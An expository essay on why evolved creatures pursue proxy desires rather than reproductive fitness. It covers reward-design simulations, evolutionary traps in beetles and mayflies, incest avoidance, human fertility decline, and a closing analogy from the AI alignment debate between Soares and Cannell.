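*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a simple example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. An individual that doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9 and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits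 to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

After the trial, these experimenters average 14/9, or about 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for individuals born with a preference for A. That advantage of about 7% per generation would double the ratio of individuals born with the preference to experimenters in ten generations. Longer trials improve the choice only slowly. An individual that tried each option five times, using up ten breeding attempts, would still choose wrongly about one time in seven.

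Offspring also arrive too late to be useful as feedback, just as Tooby and Cosmides's infant could not observe effects on fitness. According to *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, organisms therefore rely on proximate systems that work quickly enough for learning. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the problem to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, so the owner cannot tell which of millions of decisions ruined it.

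Robson compares food and other intermediate goods to the pieces in chess. Deep Blue scored positions because it could not calculate every line of play to the end of the game, and a programmer could work out suitable scores from the records of many complete games. Similarly, an inherited taste can reflect the experience of many ancestors, and it lets an organism judge a food within seconds of the first bite.

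Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that the same reasoning does not favour inherited preferences for particular actions, such as digging for a certain root, because the best actions change too quickly. Selection has had no time to make people enjoy queuing at a drive-through restaurant, but it could make them enjoy relieving their hunger, and they can work out for themselves that queuing will get them food.

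Rayo and Robson describe how a desire could combine inherited and local information. Suppose that ancestral experience suggests eating 10 units of some food, an individual's own observations suggest 6, and the two are equally reliable. The best choice is 8. An individual that wanted only offspring would eat 6, because it has no access to its ancestors' experience. If it also disliked departing from 10, with a suitable strength, it would settle on 8. In their formula the best amount is

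*x* = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*

where *s* is the amount suggested by ancestral experience, *t* is the amount suggested by the individual's observations, and *λ* is the share of the total reliability that belongs to *s*. If the individual's own observations were perfect, *λ* would be zero and wanting only offspring would again be best.

The desire for status is harder to explain. Robson thought in 2001 that it probably had a biological origin, but that nobody had yet explained it definitively. Rayo and Robson later sketched one possible explanation, that a neighbour's choice is evidence about conditions both people face. If ancestral experience and each person's observations are equally reliable, someone who sees a neighbour take 3 more units should take 2 more. This explains a desire to keep up with the neighbours better than a desire to outrank them.

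In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research. Another weakness is that these models show which tastes would have helped creatures with certain limitations, but they don't measure what human ancestors could perceive or how badly they misjudged it.

### Simulated creatures that dislike thirst

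In a simulation, researchers can set the limitations and see which desires help. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* using reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train AI models. In this method, a program receives a number called reward after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can. The simulated creatures pursued reward, but the team judged them by a separate measure, fitness.

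Each creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between creatures. Every step on which a creature was not hungry added one to its fitness, but a meal prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and after drinking it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

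The team tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Some depended on hunger alone, so they rewarded exactly what raised fitness, but many others led to higher fitness than any of these. The best gave a creature −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, which amounts to a mild dislike of thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst, but a strong penalty lowered fitness because the creatures then stayed well watered and ate too little.

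In another experiment, the food was in two boxes. A creature had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing a creature did in its youth could directly raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry creature a reward of −0.01 when a box opened and −0.05 otherwise. Creatures with this reward function spent their youth opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, while creatures whose reward depended only on eating still had to learn.

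Real animals also explore without any immediate benefit. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without a food reward, and hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating. The appeal of exploring persists even when no food follows. This counts against the view, held by some psychologists, that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food, since a learned association of that kind fades unless food keeps following.

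The best reward function in the simulation was certain to do at least as well as those that matched fitness, because the set tested included them. The experiments are informative because they show which other rewards can do much better. They do not show that evolution would find these rewards, since the team found them by testing a long list.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varied how far ahead a simulated bird could plan as it looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Some birds received a reward only for eating, while others also received one for actions they had not recently taken in the same place. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could foresee how to reach any worm, and rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. A bird that did not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the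 reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The effect was much larger when the bird could see a worm only from the worm's own square. The figures below are averages per 100,000 steps.

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | about 1 |
| Random movement | 600 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 7,450 |
| Full planner that remembers where it has looked | 11,530 |

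The bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one moving at random, because it planned with a model that could not predict where the worms would be. The best mixture of rewards weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating. These results agree with both halves of Samuelson and Swinkels' theorem, although the birds' limitations are of a different kind. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* also reports finding rewards that work better than the task's own, and suggests that such searches may be most useful when environments vary or change, or when lives are short.

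### "A thousand shards of desire"

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an informal answer in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so our ancestors could not have pursued it. Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle have reproduction as its only goal. It would eat because it knew it needed food to reproduce, and it would investigate its surroundings because it knew that curiosity had helped its ancestors reproduce.

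Yudkowsky gives a historical explanation for why we don't simply want descendants. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards such as the taste of fat. When reasoning evolved, it helped animals get the rewards they already sought, which was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a single goal. The result was "a thousand shards of desire". Robson also assumes that desires came before advanced reasoning, and points out that the brain's reward centres lie in ancient structures, whereas the frontal lobes, which handle deliberate decisions, expanded more recently.

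The point about concepts explains why nobody evolved to want inclusive fitness itself, but not why people want anything besides children, since our ancestors presumably knew what a child was. Explaining that requires either the historical argument or the economists' arguments about information, which have different implications. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, a species whose judgement improved should gradually evolve weaker tastes, because there would be fewer errors for those tastes to correct. If Yudkowsky is right, the tastes could persist long after a single goal would have served better. The economists' models cannot settle this, because they assume that selection finds the best utility function available. Rayo and Robson themselves allow that the way human desires work may be a historical accident.

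### Different motives, same choices

To predict what an animal wants, we therefore need to know what its ancestors could perceive, which of those things correlated with reproduction over many generations, and where their judgement failed. With that information, we could expect an appetite for energy-rich food or a fear of dangers that kill at the first encounter. We could not expect to derive the exact set of motives, even if we knew the species' fitness function perfectly. The simulated birds all gained fitness by eating worms, but one did best when motivated to eat and another when motivated mostly to try something new.

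Different motives can also produce identical behaviour. Imagine three creatures that face the same meals. The first judges every meal correctly and cares only about living long enough to reproduce. The second underrates every meal by 0.1 but also has a taste for food worth 0.1. The third underrates every meal by 0.3 and has a taste worth 0.3. All three accept a meal exactly when it improves their chance of surviving to reproduce, so they are equally fit and selection cannot favour one over another. The same would be true if the second creature felt discomfort worth 0.1 at refusing food instead of pleasure at eating it.

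But if all three learned to judge meals perfectly and kept their tastes, the first would behave as before. The second would start eating meals that lowered its chance of success by up to 0.1, and the third would eat meals that lowered it by up to 0.3.

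## What happens to evolved behaviour when the environment changes?

When an animal's surroundings change, its behaviour may show which cues it was following. An evolutionary trap arises when the surroundings change faster than the animal's responses do, so that a cue once associated with higher fitness, such as a colour, a smell or a glint of light, now leads it to a worse choice. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, set two conditions for a trap. Animals must prefer the worse option or show no preference, and those that choose the worse option must survive or reproduce less well than those that choose differently. An animal in poor habitat with nowhere better to go is not in a trap, because it has not passed up a better option.

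### Beetles on beer bottles

In Western Australia in the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle clinging to a discarded beer bottle and trying to mate with it. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) reports that they then laid four of these squat brown bottles, known as stubbies, on open ground, and that two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male they found stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

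Female jewel beetles are golden brown, much larger than the males and covered in small dimples. The beer bottles that males tried to mate with were also golden brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the males responded to the colour and to light reflected from the bumps. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* reports that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, and that the two biologists thought the beer bottles were a stronger stimulus than a real female. This could happen if males prefer the largest, brownest and shiniest object in sight. When females were the only such objects, that rule would have led males to large mates, and there was no selection for an upper limit.

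The evidence is slight, because it comes from a few bottles and beetles, and nobody varied the colour and the bumps separately. The harm to the males is clearer. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls ants dragging beetles off the bottles and leaving pieces of many of them on the ground. But Scientific American reported that nobody had studied the effect on the beetle population, so there is reason to doubt WGBH's account that brewers removed the bumps after learning they were harming the population.

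### Mayflies on asphalt

Some aquatic insects mistake roads for rivers. Sunlight and lamplight vibrate in all directions across their path, but light reflected from water vibrates mostly horizontally, and many aquatic insects find water by looking for this horizontal polarisation. Smooth dark surfaces polarise light in the same way. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, put the degree of polarisation at 30% to 80% for natural water and 80% to 100% for asphalt, glass buildings, black cars and solar panels at the most favourable angle. A road can therefore attract an insect that prefers stronger polarisation more than a river does.

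Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. The larvae of this mayfly live in the riverbed, and in August the adults emerge, mate and die in one night. The females first fly upstream, which makes up for the downstream drift of eggs and larvae, and then lay their eggs on the water. At the bridge, the street lamps drew them upwards, and they laid their eggs on the asphalt below the lamps. The team saw 23 mass swarms over two summers, and 99% of the corpses on the road were female.

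To test whether polarisation attracted the mayflies, the team placed two equally bright lights above the river, one of them horizontally polarised. In 1,500 photographs taken over four nights, they counted about 150,000 mayflies, with five to ten times as many at the polarised light as at the other. Their measurements showed that the bridge's asphalt polarised light horizontally, as water does, and females laid their eggs on it. The concrete pavement hardly polarised light, and females avoided it. Newly emerged males, which normally fly to the riverbank to moult, landed and moulted on the concrete.

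Polarisation is only part of the mechanism. Torch beams pulled hundreds of mayflies away from the bridge lamps, so unpolarised light attracts them too. At an unlit bridge studied by another team, females of a different mayfly species also stopped where the bridge broke the reflection from the river, but they laid their eggs in the water. Robertson and Horváth set out black and white trays of salad oil under three kinds of lamp beside tributaries of the Hudson and caught 75,992 aquatic insects. The black trays polarised the lamplight strongly and the white ones only weakly. They concluded that unpolarised light contributes more than polarised light to the strength of these traps at night.

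People who know which cue triggers a behaviour can predict what will stop it. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels because polarised light reflected from the panels attracts them. Robertson and Blumstein report that a white grid across the panels, which breaks up this reflection, removed almost all of the attraction for three insect families. Lamps at the foot of a bridge keep insects near the water, where their eggs can survive. Nobody could have derived either remedy from the fact that eggs die on dry surfaces. Pest controllers use the same kind of knowledge to set traps. Robertson (2017) describes how hunters eradicated nearly a quarter of a million feral goats with the help of "Judas" goats, which led them to the other goats that sought their company.

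Behaviour can still be surprising when the cue behind it is partly understood. Mayflies lay batches of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on shiny black cars, where the eggs dry out. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* reports that even a matt finish does not eliminate the problem.

### How common traps are, and whether populations escape

Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species whose conservation status was known. Those 43 papers covered 100 species, about half of them threatened with extinction. These counts don't measure how often a changed environment creates a trap, because researchers look for traps where they suspect them, and they may study rare species for other reasons. An earlier review, *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, found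 only a few solid examples and concluded that traps were rare, hard to detect, or both.

There is even less evidence about escape from traps. Robertson and Blumstein write that the roles of learning and evolution are unclear and poorly documented. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that traps should last longer when animals inherit their preference for a habitat than when they acquire it from early experience. When they acquire it, the offspring of a few animals that end up in the better habitat by mistake will grow up preferring it.

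Evolution can change a preference within decades, but that does not always make a population safer. In *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, Singer and Parmesan (2018) followed an isolated butterfly population in a Nevada meadow. Its caterpillars traditionally fed on a small native plant that often withered before they had finished growing. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain that stayed green, and caterpillars survived better on it. The share of tested females that preferred to lay eggs on the plantain rose from about 7% in 1982 to about 50% in 1990 and 100% in 2005, a span of 23 generations.

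Then the meadow changed owners and the cattle left. Grass grew up around the plantains and shaded them, cooling the butterflies' egg-laying sites by more than 7°C. By 2008 the population was extinct. Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to the cooling, by analogy with other butterflies. They think the population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on the native plant, which grew on drier ground that the grass did not invade.

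Fitness predicted the direction of evolution well here. The two and a colleague had warned in 1993 that the butterflies might come to depend on a practice that people could abandon faster than butterflies could evolve. Selection favoured the plantain because caterpillars fared better on it while the cattle were there, and the cattle's later departure could not affect that earlier selection.

The human taste for sugar and fat is a more familiar example. It directed our ancestors to scarce calories and now directs many people to ice cream, which *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes as sweeter, fattier and saltier than anything our ancestors ate. The essay also supposes that overeating leads to fewer dates and fewer children. That is a separate claim, since a diet can damage health without reducing the number of descendants. Researchers who study people usually speak of "mismatch",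 a broader term that covers harm to well-being as well as to fitness. (Contraception, which separates sex from births, has a more direct effect on fitness.)

### Children who grow up together

In 1891, the Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed that early closeness dampens later sexual attraction. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with the kibbutz, but some of the strongest evidence comes from Taiwan, where the anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied two forms of arranged marriage. In a "major" marriage, the bride joined her husband's family as a young adult. In a "minor" marriage, his parents adopted her as a child and raised her alongside him. The spouses were not blood relatives in either form, so the risk of inbreeding gives no reason to expect a difference, but Westermarck's mechanism predicts that couples who grew up together will desire each other less.

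Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, found from household registers that women who had to marry a childhood companion bore fewer children. In about 20,000 marriages that Wolf later reconstructed, women adopted early and married in minor marriages had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours about the extramarital affairs of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair. This is hearsay, but it counts against the idea that these women were simply in poor health or uninterested in sex.

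Minor marriages might have been unhappy for other reasons, such as poverty or harsh treatment of adopted daughters. However, *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) describes Wolf's results as showing that fertility in these marriages rose with the age at adoption and changed much more gradually after three. Poverty would not obviously produce this pattern, but harsh treatment might, since girls adopted earlier would have endured it for longer. Debra Lieberman and Donald Symons also caution that it takes many steps of inference to get from marriage records to sexual feelings.

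People raised in kibbutzim chose their own spouses, so the evidence comes from whom they married. Among nearly 3,000 of their marriages, Joseph Shepher found only 14 between members of the same childhood peer group. In eight of these, the couple had joined the same group only after the age of six, and Shepher concluded that the first six years were decisive. Luo points out that 12 of the 14 couples had come together only after the age of three, which would fit an earlier cut-off equally well. Fourteen couples are too few to settle the age. A peer group also contains only a few of a person's possible spouses, so the low total is partly to be expected. It is notable mainly because people so often marry someone who lives nearby.

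The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published a more direct challenge in 2009. They had interviewed 60 people raised in kibbutzim and found little sign of a general sexual aversion between peers. People may avoid marrying within a close-knit group for social reasons, even if they feel some attraction. The Taiwanese records are less open to this objection because the couples had to marry anyway.

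Lieberman and colleagues tried to work out which cues would have told ancestral children who their siblings were. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. The younger child can't have seen this for the older one, so it must rely on other cues, such as how long the two have lived together. Luo combined this idea with Wolf's cut-off at age three and predicted that a small age gap would strengthen the aversion only in men who lacked the newborn cue, mostly those with an older sister.

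Luo tested this on 322 Chinese students whose only sibling was of the other sex. They read a story about an adult brother and sister in a sexual relationship and rated their discomfort and disgust on a combined scale of up to 14 points. Among men without the newborn cue, the 41 whose sister was within three years of their age averaged 9.85, and the 34 with a wider gap averaged 7.15. Luo found no such difference among other men or among women. The result matches the prediction, but it concerns attitudes to other people's incest. Some researchers also reject the idea of a decisive early period. Another small study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, did not find the expected effect of living with a sibling of the other sex.

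Early closeness therefore seems to reduce attraction on average, though researchers disagree about when closeness matters most and how strong the effect is. Early closeness does not prevent all incest. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings are more common perpetrators of child sexual abuse within families than fathers or stepfathers.

### Animals that cope with novelty

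Many animals respond well to conditions their ancestors never met. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of Australian bush rats, which react more strongly to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. In such cases the old cue still works, so a biologist would be right to assume that the animal will do what is best for its fitness.

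Learning can also correct a bad response, but only if the animal notices the cue, survives its first response, experiences the outcome and can connect that outcome to the response. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road dies within minutes. A frog that lays in a pond that will dry out too early has usually left before the tadpoles die. Learning can even create a trap, as when gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which is easy food for the adults but unsuitable for their chicks. The adults get a meal every time, so nothing they experience teaches them to stop.

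Fitness reasoning can still help researchers to predict which mistakes animals will make. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, do this with signal detection theory, which weighs the cost of responding to a false cue against the cost of ignoring a true one. Suppose that a male beetle sees a shiny brown object that is a female with probability *p*. Mating with a female is worth *B*, and courting anything else costs *C*. He should approach if

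*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a male gains 50 times as much from a mating as he loses from a mistake, he should approach whenever the chance of mating exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Selection should therefore make males easy to fool. Gwynne offers a similar explanation, that sperm takes little energy to produce and males lose little from an occasional mistake. He says he has never heard of a female making a mating error.

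If people litter the roadside until only 1% of shiny brown objects are females, the same calculation implies that a male should ignore them all, but he still follows the rule that suited his ancestors. His mistakes are also more harmful than they used to be, since he doesn't leave the bottle. A biologist who knew only what males gained from mating and lost by mistakes could have predicted that they would be undiscriminating, but would have needed to know what a male looks for in a female to predict that they would court beer bottles and ignore wine bottles.

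## Do people maximise their reproductive success?

Since people can deliberately plan to have descendants, they might pursue reproduction successfully in surroundings their ancestors never met, where a jewel beetle cannot.

Anthropologists usually measure reproductive success by the number of children who survive to adulthood, and sometimes by the number of grandchildren. Having as many births as possible does not always maximise it. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" reproducing at the maximum rate would fail in practice. Parents have limited food, time and strength, so a woman who has fewer births may raise more children.

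### Four years between births

The strongest evidence that people maximise their reproductive success comes from the !Kung, who lived by hunting and gathering in the northern Kalahari when anthropologists began long-term studies of them in the 1960s. !Kung mothers near Dobe had children about four years apart and carried each child everywhere until it was about four. In 1972 the anthropologist Richard Lee calculated the weight of children a mother would have to carry each year at different birth intervals.

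The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds lay the number of eggs from which the most young survive, because each extra hatchling leaves less food for the others. In 1978 Nicholas Blurton Jones, who had trained at Oxford as a student of bird behaviour, and Richard Sibly applied the same reasoning to !Kung mothers in what they called the backload model. They added the weight of the food a family needed to Lee's figures for the weight of the children, as Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones explain in *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution*. They concluded that four-year intervals between births would give a mother the most surviving offspring.

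Suppose that a woman can bear children for *T* years, that she gives birth every *I* years, and that each child survives with probability *s*(*I*). She then raises

(*T* / *I*) × *s*(*I*)

children, and this number is largest when

*s*′(*I*) = *s*(*I*) / *I*

This is the rule that told the male dung fly when to leave. A mother should go on waiting as long as one more month adds more to a child's chance of survival than the average month of the interval. With invented survival rates and 20 fertile years, the calculation looks like this:

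| Years between births | Births | Chance that each child survives | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 40% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 65% | 2.6 |

In 1986 Blurton Jones tested the prediction against the birth histories of !Kung women. So many more children died when births were close together that intervals of about four years left the most survivors. The match between prediction and result is impressive because researchers can weigh children and food without knowing how far apart women give birth. But Blurton Jones and Sibly already knew the interval when they built the model to explain it.

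Prolonged breastfeeding, hunger and heavy work all make conception less likely, according to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. They think a woman's body adjusts her fertility mostly by responding to her physical condition, without her having to work it out. Women do notice the strain of frequent births, however. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who bears one child after another has "a permanent backache".

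### Doubts about the optimum

Disease may instead explain why the !Kung had few children. In the 1950s, herders moved into the area in larger numbers, and sexually transmitted diseases that can cause infertility became much more common. The anthropologist Henry Harpending argued that these infections affected the !Kung figures. If they did, some of the long gaps between births resulted from disease and were not the best available compromise.

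Pennington (1992), in *Did Food Increase Fertility?*, compared !Kung births before and after many of these foragers became more settled. Settled mothers have more food and carry their children less far, so under the backload model they should do best with shorter intervals between births. But their fertility did not rise, although more of their children survived. The neighbouring Herero also had low fertility, although they were already settled and kept livestock. Their fertility later rose sharply, probably because health services brought infections under control.

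Other researchers looked for the same trade-off over whole lifetimes. If closely spaced children die more often, women who have many children should lose a larger share of them. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that studies of hunter-gatherers have not yet found this, even among the !Kung. A large family may have advantages that offset the crowding, since siblings later share food, look after each other's children and support each other in disputes.

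The Ache, forest foragers in eastern Paraguay, are another difficult case. They averaged about 8 births per woman, against about 5 for the !Kung. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell describe Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's test of Ache birth spacing. Short intervals raised child mortality, but far too little to justify waiting as long as Ache mothers did. One possible reason is that grandmothers and other relatives help most when a mother has had children too quickly, which would hide the harm done by short intervals.

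Hill and Hurtado had more success predicting the age at which women first give birth. Heavier Ache women conceived again sooner, so a girl gains by growing for longer before she has children, but she also loses fertile years and may die before she starts. Weighing these effects, their model predicted a best age close to the 17.5 years they observed. With !Kung rates of growth and death, the same equations gave about 19, which was also right. But the model overestimated Ache women's weight at first birth.

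Studies of farming populations have larger samples. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a clear trade-off between the number of children and their later success in pre-industrial Finland. In most of the farming populations that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed, children in large families were more likely to die. Yet in all but one of those studies, women with more births still had more surviving children, even at the largest family sizes. If these findings are right, women who stopped having children early did not increase their reproductive success by stopping.

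These comparisons can understate or overstate how much a large family harms children's survival. Wealthy parents can afford many children and also feed them well, which hides the harm. Parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so deaths can cause large families as well as result from them. Lack's followers could avoid these problems in birds by moving hatchlings between nests, but researchers cannot do the same with human families.

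A government programme that redistributed land in rural Ethiopia allowed a comparison closer to an experiment. Where families passed on their land, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Where the state had redistributed the land, the number of siblings made little difference. Inheritance can therefore put children from large families at a disadvantage, but parents in such societies have usually responded by favouring one heir rather than by having fewer children.

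Natural selection has probably shaped the human body to avoid the most dangerous birth intervals. There is much weaker evidence that people in traditional societies had the number of children that maximised their reproductive success.

### Grandchildren in Albuquerque and Sweden

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children (recounted in Liu and Lummaa 2013), which is a difficulty for the view that people maximise their reproductive success. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists came to assume that people in such societies do not maximise fitness, because so many have few children or none. This assumption may partly explain why behavioural ecologists neglected to study these people.

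A small family could still be the best reproductive strategy if it led each child to have many more children. A father of two would have as many grandchildren as a father of four if each of his children had twice as many children. In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with moderate-sized families had the most grandchildren. They found that the men with the most children had the most grandchildren. The children of men with small families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough additional children to make up for their smaller numbers.

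People with small families still had fewer descendants in total over four generations in a Swedish study, as the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports. In the study, published in 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson used records of school marks, education and income to compare social success with reproductive success among 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. The descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, especially if the family was already well off, but they did not have more children each. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) similarly reports that people who grew up with many siblings tended to have lower incomes throughout adulthood, and that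 their own descendants were also at a disadvantage.

Some theorists suggest that small, wealthy families gain an advantage only in a famine or another crisis, so data from four peaceful generations in Sweden would not show it. Colleran (2016) replies in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that researchers have found it extremely hard to build models in which such families outlast those that have many children early. No one has found wealthy lineages turning their advantage into more descendants, either.

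Women in these countries could have many more children than they do. *Lifetime reproductive output* gives an average of 7.53 children for women among the Hutterites, a religious group in North America, and 1.97 for women in Sweden in 2010. Hutterite women lived to about 70 on average, so they did not need to live in the harsh conditions of a foraging society to have large families.

### Why families became smaller

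Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at the birth rates of a single year. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world rate at about 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. National statistics for 2024 give about 1.6 for the United States, 1.43 for Sweden and 0.75 for South Korea, while the United Nations estimates about 6 for Chad and Somalia. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The rate can exaggerate a decline when women are postponing births, but postponement cannot explain a fall from six children to one or two.

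Contraception offers a simple explanation for small families. If natural selection gave people a desire for sex and status but no particular desire for a large family, contraception lets them satisfy those desires without having children. Colleran notes that many evolutionary psychologists take this view, although almost nobody has developed it into a theoretical model. The explanation is incomplete, because French families were already shrinking in the early nineteenth century, long before the pill. Contraception helps couples have the number of children they want, but it does not explain why they want two instead of six.

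Kaplan and his colleagues think the answer lies in how parents invest in their children. Human foragers had to teach their children difficult skills, and selection may have favoured parents who adjusted their effort to how much further teaching would help. Under those conditions, extra food eventually led to more children. In a modern economy, wages depend on education, and few children die before they can benefit from it. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that parents respond by having fewer children and spending more on each, and that this now produces more wealth and fewer children than would maximise fitness. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, the same team attributes the later fall below two children to women's higher potential earnings outside the home, which made time spent on children more costly, and to more efficient birth control.

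This theory fits the results from New Mexico and Sweden, where small families made descendants richer and better educated. It explains Vining's observation less well, because rich parents could pay for several children's schooling. The behaviour of the rich is less surprising if people also seek status for its own sake. High status probably helped our ancestors find mates and feed their children, but people now often have to spend many of their fertile years studying and working to get it.

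Cultural transmission could then spread small families to people who gain nothing from them. People tend to imitate those with prestige, and if teachers, managers and celebrities have few children because of their careers, others may copy their family size along with their other behaviour. A related theory is that relatives tend to encourage births because they have a genetic interest in one another's children, and that people hear less of this encouragement as they move to cities and spend more time with strangers.

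If investment is the main cause, fertility should fall first where education most improves a child's income. If imitation is the main cause, fertility should also fall among people whose children gain little from schooling, as long as they have contact with people who already have small families. This is hard to test because schooling both raises wages and introduces children to new role models. *A synthetic biosocial model of fertility transition* (Snopkowski and Kaplan, 2014) includes investment, women's employment and changing norms in one model and applies it to 500 women in San Borja, Bolivia. Colleran suggests that different causes may explain why some families first became smaller, why the practice spread, and why it lasts.

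All these explanations depend on motives that once led to descendants but often no longer do. Selection has had only about 200 years, or roughly eight generations, to respond to the change.

### Offers that people refuse

Low fertility shows that people do not behave as if they were maximising fitness, but it does not show what they want. A couple could want ten children and be unable to afford them. The AI researcher Nate Soares uses thought experiments to separate what people want from how they behave.

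In one of Soares's thought experiments, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a new mental module. That enjoyment presumably helped your ancestors settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the module would do the same job better by calculation. If the change would make you less attractive to potential partners, the person offers to correct that too. Someone who wanted only to pass on their genes would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse, and not because they have worked out that accepting would leave them with fewer grandchildren.

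Soares then proposes a more extreme exchange, in which you die now and a being made from your atoms takes your place and does everything possible to spread your genes. This would be an excellent offer for a creature that cared only about its genes, but most people would find it horrifying.

These cases are good evidence about motives because they remove the practical reasons for wanting other things. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, since nobody has received such an offer and selection could not have prepared people for one. Soares also acknowledges the possible objection that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, or evolution would already have made it. Even if that is true, people would still be refusing the offer for reasons unrelated to fitness.

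Most people want children, and many want them very much. Soares accepts this, but asks whether parents care about their children's genes. If your children could transfer their minds to computers and leave their DNA behind, you might worry about whether they would be safe or happy, but you would probably not feel that almost everything valuable about them had gone. Similarly, adoptive parents can love a child who carries no more of their genes than a stranger does.

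The desire for children is close to a desire for fitness, but different things satisfy the two. A couple with two healthy children may feel that their family is complete, even though a third child who survived and had children of their own would nearly always increase the couple's fitness.

### Eight billion people

Soares and others raised these cases in a debate about whether AI systems will want what their developers train them to do. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replied that they had misread the human example. There are more than eight billion people, over 10,000 times as many as expected for a typical species of great ape. Cannell argues that if evolution favours genes that make many copies of themselves, then human intelligence is one of its greatest successes, whatever individual people think about when they have sex or use contraception.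 If intelligence commonly led creatures to avoid reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out for lack of children.

Critics answered that a gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, even if the total population falls, as with the selfish trait that harmed neighbours more than it helped its bearer. The relevant comparison is therefore between how many children people raise and how many they could raise. By that measure, someone who could raise five children and chooses to have one is not maximising their reproductive success, even in a population of eight billion.

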